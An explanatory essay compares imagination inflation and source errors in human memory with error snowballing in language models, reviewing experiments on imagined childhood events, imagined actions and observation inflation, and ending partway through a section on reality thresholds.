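# Imagination inflation in people and error snowballing in language models

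## Imagined events and a model's own text: the background

Imagination inflation is a rise in a person's confidence that an event happened, caused by imagining it. In *Creating False Memories*, Loftus (1997) describes an exercise in which adults picture themselves as children at home after school, hearing a strange noise outside, running to the window, tripping, and breaking the glass with a hand. Some of them later rate the accident as more likely to have happened than they did before. The effect varies in degree and can occur even for events that never happened. According to *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs*, imagining an event can raise people's confidence that it happened, lead them to believe that they were somehow involved, or produce a full memory of it.

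Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can fail in a similar way. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 said it was not and gave the factors as 13 × 745, although in a separate session it rejected 13 as a factor. They used the term snowballing for cases where a model makes further false statements because it has already written one.

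The pattern also appears in models newer than GPT-4. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) covers Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). An unsupported claim was 1.28 to 2.85 times as likely to follow another unsupported claim as to follow a supported one, and the ratio rose with model size. Some of that gap comes from topics on which a model was unreliable throughout. When only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims are counted, the ratios fall to between 1.08 and 1.71. Snowballing would produce ratios above one, but the ratios alone cannot prove that the first unsupported claim caused the second.

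In both failures, people or models later give too much weight to something they produced themselves. Whether both result from the same mistake depends on how people judge where a memory came from and what information a model has when it writes.

### How people judge where a memory came from

Reality monitoring means judging whether a memory came from perception or from one's own mind. The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the idea in 1981. In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out a wider framework for how people judge where their memories came from, including whether a story came from a newspaper or a neighbour.

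The framework holds that people infer a memory's origin from what the memory is like, because it carries no label that gives its origin. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, list the features that can serve as cues: place and time, sensory detail such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of the mental operations used in reasoning or imagining. On average, memories of perceived events have more sensory detail and more information about place and time, while memories of imagined events have more traces of mental operations. Someone unsure whether they took a pill this morning or only thought about it might recall the taste of the water and the cold bathroom floor, and conclude that they took it.

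These differences are averages, and the two kinds of memory overlap. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, as Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* points out, so the same reliance on vividness that usually leads a person to the right answer will sometimes lead them to mistake a dream for a real event. The more perceptual detail an imagined event has, the harder it is to tell from a real one. In an experiment that Garrison and colleagues cite, people heard some words from a speaker and imagined others. They were more likely to claim later that they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice rather than their own. But the more mental effort people put into producing a word or an image, the better they are at recognising it later as their own.

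Most of these judgements are quick. When a mistake would be serious, people slow down and draw on other knowledge. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone with a clear memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party may come to doubt it because they know Frank was out of town that night.

In a study by Garrison and colleagues, 45 young adults also mistook imagined words for perceived ones more readily than the reverse. The researchers gave them familiar word pairs, such as "Laurel and Hardy". Sometimes the participants saw or heard both words, and sometimes they got only the first and had to supply the second. Later they got the first word again and had to decide whether they had perceived its partner, imagined it, or never encountered the pair. The bias may arise partly because people expect to remember making something up, so they attribute a memory with no trace of effort to the outside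 world. Participants judged the source more accurately for pairs they had said aloud than for pairs they had said only in their heads. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) have since given language models a similar word-pair task in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*.

### How a model writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes all the text so far as input and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model then picks one token, either the most probable (greedy decoding) or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. The next step starts from the longer text.

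Write *x* for the text the model receives, such as a question, and *y* for its answer, made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T. The probability of the whole answer is then a product with one factor for each token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The bar means "given". The first factor depends only on the question, the second depends on the question and the first token, and so on to the end. This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any sequence of events and does not by itself imply that errors spread. But the formula has no term for whether a token is true, so once the model produces a mistaken token, it moves to the right of the bar like any other and joins the question as an input to every later step.

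Suppose that, on the question about 9677, a model gives "No" a probability of 0.55 and "Yes" 0.45. Greedy decoding writes "No". The model then predicts how a text containing the question and the answer "No" would continue, and such texts tend to continue with factors. The text doesn't show that the two answers were nearly tied, because "No" is the same token whether its probability was 0.55 or 0.99. A later step could in principle recompute the probabilities, since everything before the answer is still available. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training discourages this by teaching models to produce continuations consistent with the existing text.

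A language model's context is all the text it reads when it produces its next token. In a chat, the context usually starts with a system message, which contains a developer's standing instructions. The user's messages and the model's replies come next, often along with documents or the output of other programs. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, so the software starts each message with a role marker, a hidden tag that identifies the message as the system's, the user's or the model's.

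Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, compare the context to a short-term memory that keeps every turn word for word and that the model rereads at every step. Every entry has the same form, and only the role marker sets the model's messages apart from the rest. Human memory is nearly the reverse. A person's memory of an event fades and changes, and it has no label, but it is rich in cues to its source. The record in a model's context is labelled and does not fade while it stays there, but apart from the marker, a sentence the model wrote is no different from the same sentence written by a user. When the sentences differ, the wording might still give a clue to the author, since a model's prose has habits of its own.

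The marker can also be wrong about authorship, because it assigns a passage to a role whether or not the passage came from there. When Li and colleagues tested how models represent their own messages, they put the same prepared text into the model's turn, the user's turn and the system message, and changed only the marking. A passage that someone else places in the model's turn, as if the model had written it, is called a prefill. Developers have used prefills for harmless purposes, such as starting an answer in the format they want. Researchers can use them to test whether one mistake leads to another. Models make most of their natural mistakes on hard questions, so a second mistake after a first may only mean that the question was hard. With a prefill, an experimenter can plant the same error in an easy question and a hard one, or in the model's turn and the user's, and see what changes.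 However, the model might never have made the planted error itself, and it may react to the error as foreign.

Reasoning models are trained to write out long working before they answer. The working consists of ordinary tokens, and each joins the context for the tokens after it, so the formula above still applies, with the working counted as the first part of *y*. The model no longer has to settle a hard question in the single step that produces "Yes" or "No". It can first test divisors one by one and write down what it finds. It can also write that an earlier line was wrong, and this correction then becomes an input just as the error did. However, any error in the working also stays in the context, and a longer text has more places for errors.

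### Source error and over-reliance

A person can come to trust their own idea too much in two ways, and most of the comparison between people and models depends on distinguishing these two ways.

A source error is a mistake about where the content of a memory came from. The adult who pictured the broken window during an exercise, and now remembers it as a childhood event, has made this mistake. Loftus describes source confusion as a state in which the content of a memory has become separated from its source. Given the error, the adult's trust in the memory is reasonable enough, because people should believe what they saw over what they made up. That trust should go away once the adult recognizes that the memory came from the exercise.

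Over-reliance means giving a claim more weight than its source justifies. For example, someone guesses that a drive will take two hours, remembers that this was a guess, and still plans the whole day around it as though it came from a timetable. Reminding them that they guessed does no good, because they already know.

Research on misinformation suggests that people can know where a detail came from and still wrongly trust it. In these experiments, people witness an event, read an account of it that contains false details, and then take a memory test. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* (Dudek and Polczyk, 2025) describes participants who gave the false detail on the test even though they could tell the researchers which detail came from which material (a yellow car in the original, say, and a red one in the later account). This evidence is limited because the question about sources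 comes after the test, and a participant may not have had both colours in mind while answering. The false detail also came from other people, so the case is related to trusting one's own guess but not the same. Conversely, some people vividly remember events that they no longer believe took place.

The right weight for a model's own text depends on how the model arrived at it, and is seldom zero. The bare "No" about 9677 adds no evidence about the number, because everything that went into it was already in the question and the model's parameters, apart from any random draw. A careful reader who knew this would be exactly as unsure after reading the "No" as before. But models learn mostly from text by people, and a person who writes "No, it is not prime" has usually checked, so in that text the word is good evidence about what follows. A model that has learned this pattern may give its own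 "No" the same weight, even when the answer was nearly a coin-flip. Correct working does provide something to build on. If a model has correctly written that 9677 divided by 7 leaves a remainder, later steps can use that result without repeating the division.

Psychologists usually explain imagination inflation as a source error. A competing, or perhaps complementary, explanation is familiarity. Imagining an event makes it come to mind more easily, and people may take that ease as a sign that the event happened. The review *Imagination and Memory* finds evidence for both explanations.

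Both readings of snowballing appear in the literature. Ranjan and colleagues give the source-error reading when they warn that a conversational AI unable to tell its output from a user's words will treat its own mistakes as facts from the user. Zhang and colleagues write that a model "over-commits to early mistakes", which fits over-reliance and does not require confusion about who wrote what. Neither experiment shows which reading is correct. Ranjan and colleagues asked models where single words had come from but did not test whether the models built on false ones. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could recognise their false claims as false but did not ask them who had made the claims.

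The two readings predict different things. If snowballing is a source error, a model that builds on its mistake should also misattribute the mistake when someone asks about it, and clearer marking of authorship should help. If it is over-reliance, the model can correctly name itself as the author and still build on the mistake. A model can also continue a text without judging where it came from, which people rarely do, and the process that answers "who wrote this?" may play no part in the writing. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used that information when writing. A stronger test moves one false sentence between the model's turn and the user's, without changing any words, and measures whether the model corrects it equally often in both places.

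## Experiments in which imagining an event made people surer that it happened

In 1996 Garry, Manning, Loftus and Sherman published the experiment that gave imagination inflation its name. They asked 38 college students to complete the Life Events Inventory, rating how sure they were that each of 40 events had happened to them as children, from 1 (definitely did not happen) to 8 (definitely did). The researchers were interested in eight of the events, which they expected most students to rate as unlikely. These included breaking a window with one's hand and, according to a 1997 University of Washington press release, getting into trouble for calling 911 and finding a ten-dollar bill in a parking lot.

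Two weeks later each student imagined four of the eight events. Different students imagined different events, so the researchers could compare ratings of the same event between students who had imagined it and students who had not. Each exercise took about a minute. While picturing the broken window, students answered questions, such as what had made them trip. The experimenters then claimed to have misplaced the first set of answers and asked the students to fill in the list again. This cover story, which Dudek and Polczyk describe, gave the students a reason for the second rating unrelated to imagination.

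Among events that students had first rated between 1 and 4, 34% of the imagined ones got a higher rating the second time, compared with 25% of the others. For the broken window, the figures were 24% and 12%. The difference was in the same direction for all eight events, but it was based on few ratings. Brewin and Andrews (2016) review this experiment and those that followed in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*. They count 112 low first ratings for imagined events and 119 for the others, which means that about 38 ratings rose for imagined events and about 30 for the others.

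The analysis had two other weaknesses. A count of rises treats a move from 1 to 2 the same as a move from 1 to 8, so the percentages don't show how much confidence grew. The statistical test treated each event as a single case and compared how often its ratings rose with and without imagining. The researchers did not test the average change for each student. Brewin and Andrews point out that such a count includes several ratings from the same person, whereas the usual statistical tests assume independent observations.

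### Whether the ratings would have risen anyway

A quarter of the low ratings rose for events the students had not imagined. In 2001 Pezdek and Eddy attributed both this rise and the rise for imagined events to regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low or high measurement to be followed by one closer to the average.

Suppose 100 people are all moderately doubtful about an event, and each person's true confidence is 4 on the rating scale. Their ratings vary by chance, so each person is equally likely to write 3 or 5 on a given day. The first time, about 50 people write 3 and 50 write 5. A researcher who wants to study unlikely events keeps only the 50 ratings of 3. When these 50 people rate the event again, about 25 write 3 and 25 write 5. Their average has risen from 3 to 4, and half of them seem to have grown more confident, although nobody has changed their mind. The average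 for the people who began at 5 falls to 4 in the same way, so the average for all 100 stays at 4.

Pezdek and Eddy repeated the 1996 experiment, with some changes, on 43 students and 32 older adults. Ratings rose for events that people had first rated as unlikely and fell for events that they had first rated as likely, as expected from regression to the mean. But ratings of the unlikely events rose more often when people had imagined the events (39%) than when they had not (25%). The average rise was 1.13 points for imagined events and 0.68 points for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

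Garry and colleagues replied the same year. They agreed that regression lifts low ratings, but argued that it does so equally whether or not anyone has imagined the event, so the unimagined events show how much drift to expect. In the example above, drift alone raises ratings by 1 point. If ratings of an imagined event rose by 1.5 points, regression would not explain the extra half-point. Garry and colleagues also corrected the objection by noting that ratings drift toward the average for the events in question, not the middle of the scale, so drift would not carry an event's average rating from 2 to 4.

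The reply's logic is sound. An experiment with a comparison group can measure the effect of imagining even when regression is strong, and Pezdek and Eddy's own figures show a gap of about half a point in the predicted direction. But the reply also contains data that make the 1996 result look fragile. Of all 152 ratings in each condition, including those for events that students had first rated as likely, 42 rose after imagining and 38 rose without it, by an average of 3.0 and 2.5 points respectively. Garry and colleagues looked only at unlikely events because they wanted to know what happens when people imagine something that probably did not occur, but most of the difference between the conditions depends on that choice.

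Brewin and Andrews found nine data sets from later experiments that showed significant inflation and also reported how ratings of the unimagined events changed. Most of the studies used events that people had first rated as unlikely, so regression to the mean should have raised those ratings each time. They rose in five data sets and fell in four. Regression was therefore too weak in these experiments to have produced much of the effect.

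Imagining an event may also jog a real memory. Someone who pictures a childhood accident may recall that it did happen and rightly become more confident. Mazzoni and Memon tested this by asking people to imagine having a skin sample removed from their little finger as a child, a procedure that doctors had never used in the country where the study took place. People still grew more confident that this had happened to them after imagining it, though by less than half a point, while those who had not imagined it grew less confident. The published test combined this event with a real procedure, the extraction of a milk tooth. Recovered memories are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the evidence is a small rise in one study.

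### How large the rise is

Brewin and Andrews searched for every experiment up to the end of 2015 that had adults imagine childhood events, included a comparison condition and measured, before and after, how confident people were that the events had happened. They found 16 articles with 19 data sets. Of the 17 data sets with a valid test of the effect on average ratings, 11 showed a significant effect. In 13 of the 14 data sets that reported average ratings from before and after the exercise, imagining added 1 point or less on a 7- or 8-point scale, and the average stayed in the lower half.

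The one large effect came from a study by Sharman and Barnier. Average ratings of imagined events rose from about 2 to 5.5, but ratings of unimagined events also rose, from about 2 to 4. The researchers had replaced most of the distinctive events on the usual list with vaguer ones, such as giving someone a gift for no special reason. Nearly everyone has done this but may easily overlook it on the first rating. Brewin and Andrews suspect that much of the rise in this study came from real memories.

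Inflation also seems to depend on the kind of event and how people imagine it. In one experiment with 145 students, only plausible events showed significant inflation. Marsh and colleagues found the effect in two experiments when people imagined the scene as an outside observer, but not when they imagined it through their own eyes. Imagining a childhood event more often has had no clear influence. Three of the datasets come from experiments that varied the number of imaginings up to five, and none showed significant inflation.

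The most informative recent test is a registered report by Dudek and Polczyk, published in August 2025. For a registered report, a journal reviews and accepts the study plan before the researchers collect data, so they cannot choose their hypotheses to suit the results, and the journal cannot reject the paper because the results are uninteresting. Dudek and Polczyk published their plan, which called for 300 participants, in February 2024. Of the 375 people who started the study, 306 finished, and the analysis covered 279, most of them young women.

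The experiment had three steps, about a week apart. Participants first rated online how confident they were that each of 20 events had happened to them before age ten. The list included six target events and three absurd ones, such as winning a million zlotys, to catch people who were not paying attention. In the second step, they came to a laboratory, supposedly to practise a technique for controlling their dreams. They imagined three of the six target events, which a computer picked at random, and typed a description of what they had imagined. In the third step, they rated the events again.

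On the 8-point scale, confidence rose by 0.74 points (standard error 0.10) for imagined events and by 0.18 points (standard error 0.07) for the others. Imagining therefore added 0.56 points, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. Regression to the mean, practice with the list and anything else that affected both sets of events can explain at most about a quarter of the rise for imagined events.

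Brewin and Andrews's review includes four older datasets that also give a single average change for each condition: one from Heaps and Nash, two from Horselenberg and colleagues, and one from Pezdek and Eddy. The table compares them with the new result.

| Experiment | People | Change, imagined | Change, not imagined | Difference | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaps and Nash | 55 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.26 | Yes, on a one-sided test |
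| Horselenberg and colleagues, first study (7-point scale) | 34 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.10 | No |
| Horselenberg and colleagues, second study (7-point scale) | 45 | 0.51 | −0.02 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Pezdek and Eddy (events first rated 1 to 4) | 75 | 1.13 | 0.68 | 0.45 | No |
| Dudek and Polczyk | 279 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.56 | Yes |

All five differences are in the same direction, and the largest experiment had the largest difference. An effect produced by small samples and selective publication should have shrunk in a large study with a plan fixed in advance. The two nonsignificant results came from experiments with 34 and 75 people, which could easily miss an effect of half a point.

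Dudek and Polczyk mainly tested whether people who distrust their memories are more prone to inflation. They measured two lasting forms of distrust, the belief that one forgets things and the belief that one remembers things that never happened. Neither was noticeably related to inflation (the correlations were −0.06 and 0.05), and the data were six to eight times as likely if there was no relationship as if there was one. The researchers also tried to make about half of the participants distrust their memories just before the second rating. They asked these participants to recall eight childhood events, which is hard enough to make people doubt their memory, and then falsely told them that they had done badly at memorising a list of words. Trust in memory fell from about 71% to 53%, but inflation did not increase. The participants still trusted their memories to some extent, and the feedback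 concerned memory in general, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if someone doubted a particular childhood memory.

Some participants also received help in telling imagined events from real ones. One aid was to imagine the scene through their own eyes. The other was a questionnaire, given before the second rating, about how plausible the same events were for a typical Polish child. Among people whose trust the researchers had not altered, ratings of imagined events rose by 1.15 points with neither aid, 0.63 with one and 0.40 with both. Only the difference between neither and both was significant. An earlier experiment by Sharman, Garry and Hunt had also found that two aids protected people but one alone did not. Among people whose trust the researchers had lowered, the aids made no significant difference. Distrust may have blocked their benefit, but a direct test found no such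 interaction.

### Actions, where the experimenter knows the truth

Researchers can almost never verify whether a student broke a window at the age of seven. Experiments with simple actions avoid this problem because researchers can see whether a participant performs the action in the laboratory. Participants in these experiments also have to say whether they did something, imagined it or only heard about it, whereas participants in studies of childhood events rate how likely it is that an event happened.

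*Imagination inflation for action events* (Goff and Roediger, 1998) introduced the standard design. In the first session, people heard short instructions such as "Break the toothpick". They performed some of the actions, imagined performing others, and only heard the rest. In a second session ten minutes, a day, a week or two weeks later, they imagined performing actions one, three or five times, including some actions that were not in the first session. In a final test, they had to identify the actions from the first session and say whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one.

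The more often people imagined an action in the second session, the more often they claimed to have performed it in the first. This held for actions they had only heard about in the first session and for actions that were new in the second. People who claim to have performed a new action both place it in the wrong session and mistake imagining it for performing it. This is a source error in the strict sense. Recovered memories cannot explain it, because the experimenters knew which actions each person had performed. Regression to the mean cannot explain it either, because the researchers did not select the actions for low first ratings.

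Thomas and Loftus used the same procedure with bizarre actions as well as common ones, in case people confuse imagining breaking a toothpick with really doing it only because the action is so ordinary. Imagining increased false memories of both kinds of action. In *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?*, Seamon, Philbin and Harrison (2006) found that imagining bizarre actions also led to false memories outside the laboratory. They took participants on a walk around a campus, stopping at various places for familiar or bizarre actions. One group performed some actions and imagined performing others, while a second group watched the experimenter perform some and imagined the experimenter performing others. A day later, participants took a second walk with some of the old actions and some new ones, and two weeks after that they took a memory test on the first walk.

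Imagining an action once was enough to produce false memories of performing it, whether the action was bizarre or familiar. The second group, who imagined the experimenter performing the actions, formed false memories of the experimenter doing so. The effect therefore does not depend on mentally rehearsing one's own movements. For childhood events, the University of Washington release also reports inflation when people imagined the events happening to others, though the effect was strongest when they imagined themselves.

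Thomas and Bulevich studied ageing using false memories of having performed an action. Older adults generally remember the circumstances of an event less well than younger adults, either because they store less about them or because they have trouble using what they stored. The researchers varied the delay before the test and the instructions given during it. Their results suggest that older adults store useful information about the circumstances but have difficulty retrieving it. A false memory of having performed an action can therefore coexist with stored information that would correct it.

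Imagining can also reduce memory errors. Maraver, Lapa and colleagues (2021), in *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences*, studied a common error in which people read that a karate champion hit a cinder block and later remember reading that the champion broke it. Instructions to imagine can reduce errors like this one, and have also reduced errors in which people study a list of related words and then "remember" a related word that was not on it. Maraver and colleagues had people imagine the sentences while first reading them, whereas Goff and Roediger had people imagine actions in a second session, after the original experience. Imagining during the original experience adds detail to the memory being tested, but imagining later creates a second memory that people can confuse with the first.

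### Confidence, belief and recollection

The childhood and action experiments measure different things, but researchers have often called both kinds of result false memories. A rise from 2 to 3 on the 8-point scale is imagination inflation, but the person still thinks the event probably did not happen. Average ratings usually stay in the lower half of the scale, so some researchers prefer to say that imagining weakens disbelief.

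A person can firmly believe that an event happened without recollecting it. In an example from Brewin and Andrews, someone might be sure that they visited New York at the age of two, because their parents have photographs of the visit, but recall nothing of it. Recollection means re-experiencing the event in some way, usually as a visual image, and it can also occur without belief. Brewin and Andrews reserve the term "full memory" for recollections that a person trusts to be accurate.

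People often blur the distinction between remembering and believing when they talk about their memories. In one study, two-thirds of the participants seemed to claim that they remembered footage of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn, although no such footage exists. When the researchers questioned them in more detail, 80% of these claims turned out to describe beliefs rather than recollections. Counting the initial answers as false memories would have greatly overstated how many there were.

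Few of the experiments on imagining childhood events measured recollection. Three datasets in the review did, using a scale from no memory to a clear and complete one. Imagining the event raised these ratings in two of the datasets but not in the third. Neither of the two studies that showed an increase reported how many people ended up with a clear and complete memory.

When people had a reason to think that an event was real, imagining it has been associated with larger changes in belief. In false feedback experiments, researchers tell participants that a computer program or a therapist has judged some event likely to have happened to them. Eight datasets from these experiments found that belief rose by more than 2 points on average, and six of the eight combined the feedback with guided imagining. Only one of the 11 datasets with smaller rises combined the two. Imagining may not explain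 the whole difference, because the studies also suggested different events. Many of the large effects concerned food, and an event such as learning to love asparagus is more believable than most childhood events.

The best evidence on full false memories comes from implantation experiments. The experimenter asks a parent about a participant's childhood, invents an event that the parent says never happened, and tells the participant that the parent remembers it. The participant then tries to recall the event over two or three interviews, sometimes with the help of a doctored photograph or instructions to imagine the scene. Brewin and Andrews collected 22 datasets, in which an average of 47% of participants reported some recollection, including vague images and speculation. The average fell to 25% when researchers excluded images that people did not experience as memories, and was 15% for full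 memories.

The three averages come from different, partly overlapping groups of studies, so comparing them doesn't show what share of the people who met a looser definition also met a stricter one. In the eight datasets that give a rate for full memories, about 33% of participants had any recollection and 15% had a full memory, weighted by sample size. So a little under half of the people who recalled something also trusted the recollection, whereas comparing the 47% and 15% averages would give about a third.

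To test whether imagining an event contributes to false memories of it, Hyman and Pentland told 65 students that they had once knocked over a punch bowl at a wedding. Between attempts to recall the event, some students only thought about it, and others followed instructions to picture it. Clear false memories appeared in 9% of the students who only thought about it and 25% of those who pictured it. Across all the implantation studies, 46% of participants had some recollection of the suggested event when every condition included guided imagining, compared with 27% when none did.

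Those rates come from researchers who read or listened to what participants said and judged whether they had a memory. When participants rated their own memories, ratings were no higher in studies with guided imagining than in studies without it, and in Hyman and Pentland's experiment the students who imagined the event were, if anything, slightly less confident. A participant who has just pictured a punch bowl can describe it in detail, and a researcher may mistake this description for a memory even if the participant knows they imagined it. In an experiment by Otgaar and colleagues about a hot air balloon ride, researchers judged that 36% of participants had a memory of the ride, but only 20% of participants said they had one.

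To make eight implantation studies comparable, Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2017) scored the original reports of 423 participants by the same seven criteria, which included whether people described images, added details of their own and said that they remembered. They classed 30.4% of the cases as false memories and another 23% as accepting the event to some degree. The rate of false memories reached 46.1% when the suggestion contained personal details, participants had to imagine the event and no photograph showed it. Their overall rate is twice that of Brewin and Andrews, probably in part because they did not require separate evidence that participants trusted the memory.

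Both estimates apply to people who had heard from a trusted source that the event was real. The closest figure for imagining alone is from the 1996 experiment, where six of the 112 low ratings for imagined events rose to 8, compared with two of the 119 for events that students had not imagined. This difference of about 4 percentage points may overstate how often a minute of imagining produced a full memory, because a rating of 8 expresses certainty that the event happened, and a person can be certain of an event without recalling it.

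## Why imagining has this effect

Psychologists explain imagination inflation in three main ways: source confusion, familiarity and plausibility. People are likely to confuse the source of an imagined scene when it has some of the detail typical of real events. Familiarity is the feeling that arises when an imagined event comes to mind easily. On the plausibility account, imagining an event makes people think it more likely to have happened to someone like them. For example, a person who has just pictured breaking a window as a child may conclude that a clumsy child could well have done that.

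These accounts differ in what the person gets wrong. In source confusion, the person is wrong about where the scene came from, which is a source error. In the familiarity account, the person is wrong about what caused a feeling, but may know that the scene came from an exercise. In the plausibility account, the person gives too much weight to a scene they know they made up. This is over-reliance, and it requires no mistake about origins. The accounts are compatible, and the same person could make all of these mistakes at once.

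### Imagined scenes that resemble memories

Many real memories of childhood are faint and fragmentary, and imagining a childhood event produces similar fragments, so the two are easy to confuse. Two experiments, one with children and one with adults, tested this by having people imagine fictitious events in either the distant or the recent past. Both groups grew more confident about the distant events they had imagined, but not about the recent ones. Source confusion predicts this if memories of recent events are so detailed that people can tell imagined events apart from them. The familiarity account has more difficulty explaining the result, because imagining should make a recent event come to mind just as easily as a distant one. But people may expect to remember recent events clearly and so ignore a feeling of familiarity alone.

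If source confusion is the cause, people should also make more errors when they imagine in more sensory detail. An experiment with eyewitnesses found something similar. Researchers suggested fictitious events to witnesses and asked some of them where the events took place and what things looked like. These witnesses were much more likely to say later that they "definitely" remembered the events than witnesses who heard the same suggestions without the questions.

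Experiments on imagined actions often combine sensory detail with repetition. Thomas and Bulevich (2006), in *Effective Cue Utilization Reduces Memory Errors in Older Adults*, told people to imagine kissing a frog, including its colour and its feel against their lips. Two weeks later, younger adults claimed to have performed 20% of the new actions they had imagined five times, compared with 3% of those they had not imagined. Everyone received the sensory prompts, so this difference cannot show what the detail contributed. Thomas, Bulevich and Loftus (2003), in *Exploring the role of repetition and sensory elaboration in the imagination inflation effect*, examined both factors. Distinguishing them matters because repetition alone may mislead people who have forgotten the original session, even if they do not confuse imagined details with real ones.

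Real memories can also supply the detail that makes an imagined scene convincing. Devitt et al. (2016) took details from people's own memories and recombined them into events that never happened. People sometimes accepted these combinations as memories, more often after briefly imagining them. This fits source confusion, since every part of such a scene comes from something the person experienced.

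If sensory detail were the main cause, people with vivid imagery should be especially prone to inflation. Dudek and Polczyk cite one study that found this link and three that did not. In their own experiment, the vividness of people's imagery did not predict how much their ratings changed. But this was a weak test, because the analysis combined imagined and unimagined events.

### Ease that feels like familiarity

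Fluency is psychologists' term for how easily the mind processes something. People often notice this ease without knowing its cause. Bernstein (2005) describes an experiment in which words became easier to process when the same word had appeared just before. This made the words feel familiar, but how people explained the feeling depended on whether they had noticed the earlier word. Those who had not noticed it could attribute the familiarity to the list they had studied.

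On this account, an imagination exercise works like the earlier word. It makes the broken window come to mind easily at the second rating, and the person attributes that ease to childhood rather than to the exercise. Other ways of making an event come to mind should then also raise confidence that it happened. Sharman, Garry and Beuke (2004), in *Imagination or exposure causes imagination inflation*, reported that exposure to an event can raise confidence without an instruction to imagine it. Tasks such as paraphrasing a description of the event or unscrambling its words have this effect too. These results favour the familiarity explanation, though someone who paraphrases a sentence about a broken window may also picture the scene.

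Imagining can also change judgements that are not about the past. In another set of experiments, people who imagined lifting a heavy object gave higher estimates of how much they could lift than people who had not imagined it. There was no past event to misremember, so the usual form of source confusion cannot explain the result. The researchers attributed it to familiarity, but imagining the lift may also have made it seem more feasible, which is closer to an explanation based on plausibility.

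Manning, in *Imagination inflation with posttest delays*, predicted from the familiarity account that inflation should grow with time, because people who forget what they imagined can no longer trace the familiarity to the exercise. False memories of actions do become more common with time. In Thomas and Bulevich's first experiment, younger adults claimed after two days to have performed 1% of the new actions they had imagined five times, and 20% after two weeks. Among older adults, the figures were 17% and 41%. But source confusion predicts the same pattern, because people also forget the details that would identify a scene as imagined.

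Sharman, Garry and Hunt designed the two aids that Dudek and Polczyk later used, each aimed at one mechanism. The first has people imagine the event through their own eyes. People tend to recall old events from an outside observer's viewpoint, so the imagined scene should not resemble a childhood memory. The second, a plausibility questionnaire, gives people another explanation for why the events on the list feel familiar. If either mechanism were the whole cause, the matching aid should have been enough alone, but in both studies only the combination gave clear protection. This suggests that both mechanisms contribute. Another possibility is that familiarity alone causes the effect, and using two aids makes it more obvious that the familiarity came from the experiment.

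### Whether the event seems likely

The results of Devitt and colleagues also give some support to the plausibility account. People accepted a false combination more often when it changed only some details of a real event. The researchers think that such combinations were both more plausible and easier to imagine, so the finding does not separate the effect of plausibility from the effect of ease. The experiment with 145 students provides better evidence, because only plausible events showed significant inflation. In another experiment, however, imagining influenced false memories of high- and low-plausibility events equally.

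A rise in plausibility is not always enough to produce imagination inflation. *Disentangling imagination inflation* (Shapero, 2007) describes a study in which 133 students came to rate some unlikely childhood events as more plausible, but their ratings of belief that the events had happened to them, and of memory for the events, did not rise.

In *Creating bizarre false memories through imagination* (2002), Thomas and Loftus reported false memories of bizarre actions, such as sitting on dice. These findings are compatible with the plausibility account, because an action that would be bizarre at home is quite plausible in a laboratory where the participant has just done a dozen others like it. The experiment shows that people can form false memories of actions that aren't part of everyday life, but not that they will accept an event they consider impossible.

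### Memories of actions that people only watched

People can also form false memories of doing something after watching someone else do it. Lindner and colleagues (2010), in *Observation Inflation*, had people read short instructions, such as "Shake the bottle", and carry out some of them. The participants then watched another person perform actions, including some they had not performed. In a surprise test two weeks later, they were more likely to claim they had performed an action if they had watched it.

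The effect remained when the researchers removed the overlap in sensory detail between performing and watching. They concluded that source confusion does not easily explain the effect and proposed motor simulation instead. Watching a movement activates some of the same motor processes as making it, and people may later take traces of this activity as evidence that they acted. If so, imagining an action could mislead people in the same way, even when the image contains little sensory detail.

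Experiments on this proposal have given conflicting results. Echterhoff, Lindner and Schain (2016), in *Other-self confusions in action memory*, argue that motor processes play a role. Some studies have found less observation inflation when people make a conflicting movement while watching, but *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* reports no such reduction when people recalled the actions instead of recognising them from a list. Kashihara, Kanayama and colleagues (2017), in *Attentive Observation Is Essential for the Misattribution of Agency to Self-Performance*, directed 54 people's attention either to the actor or to irrelevant background objects, and found that observation inflation depends on attending to the action.

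The usual test may produce some of the errors. Neszmélyi and Pfister (2024), in *Observation inflation as source confusion*, point out that the test covers only the first phase and offers answers such as "performed", "read" or "not presented". A participant who remembers watching an action has no answer that fits and may choose "performed" as the closest. Neszmélyi and Pfister therefore combined the two phases into one online session and tested memory the next day. For each instruction in that session, participants moved a pictured object into a box, ordered an artificial agent to move it, or only read the instruction.

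In the second experiment, participants could also name the agent as the source. They claimed the agent's actions as their own about as often as they attributed their own actions to the agent. This suggests that people confuse similar sources in both directions, rather than having a special tendency to claim other people's actions. However, moving an object on a screen is a much poorer experience than shaking a real bottle, and may leave fewer traces of having acted.

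### A threshold for what is real

Source confusion does not explain how much detail an imagined scene needs before people mistake it for a real one. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) addressed a related question about perception. They compared three possibilities. The mind may keep imagined and perceived signals apart. It may discount whatever matches the image a person intends to form, so that someone imagining a pattern overlooks a real one. Or it may combine the two signals and judge the result real if its strength crosses a threshold.

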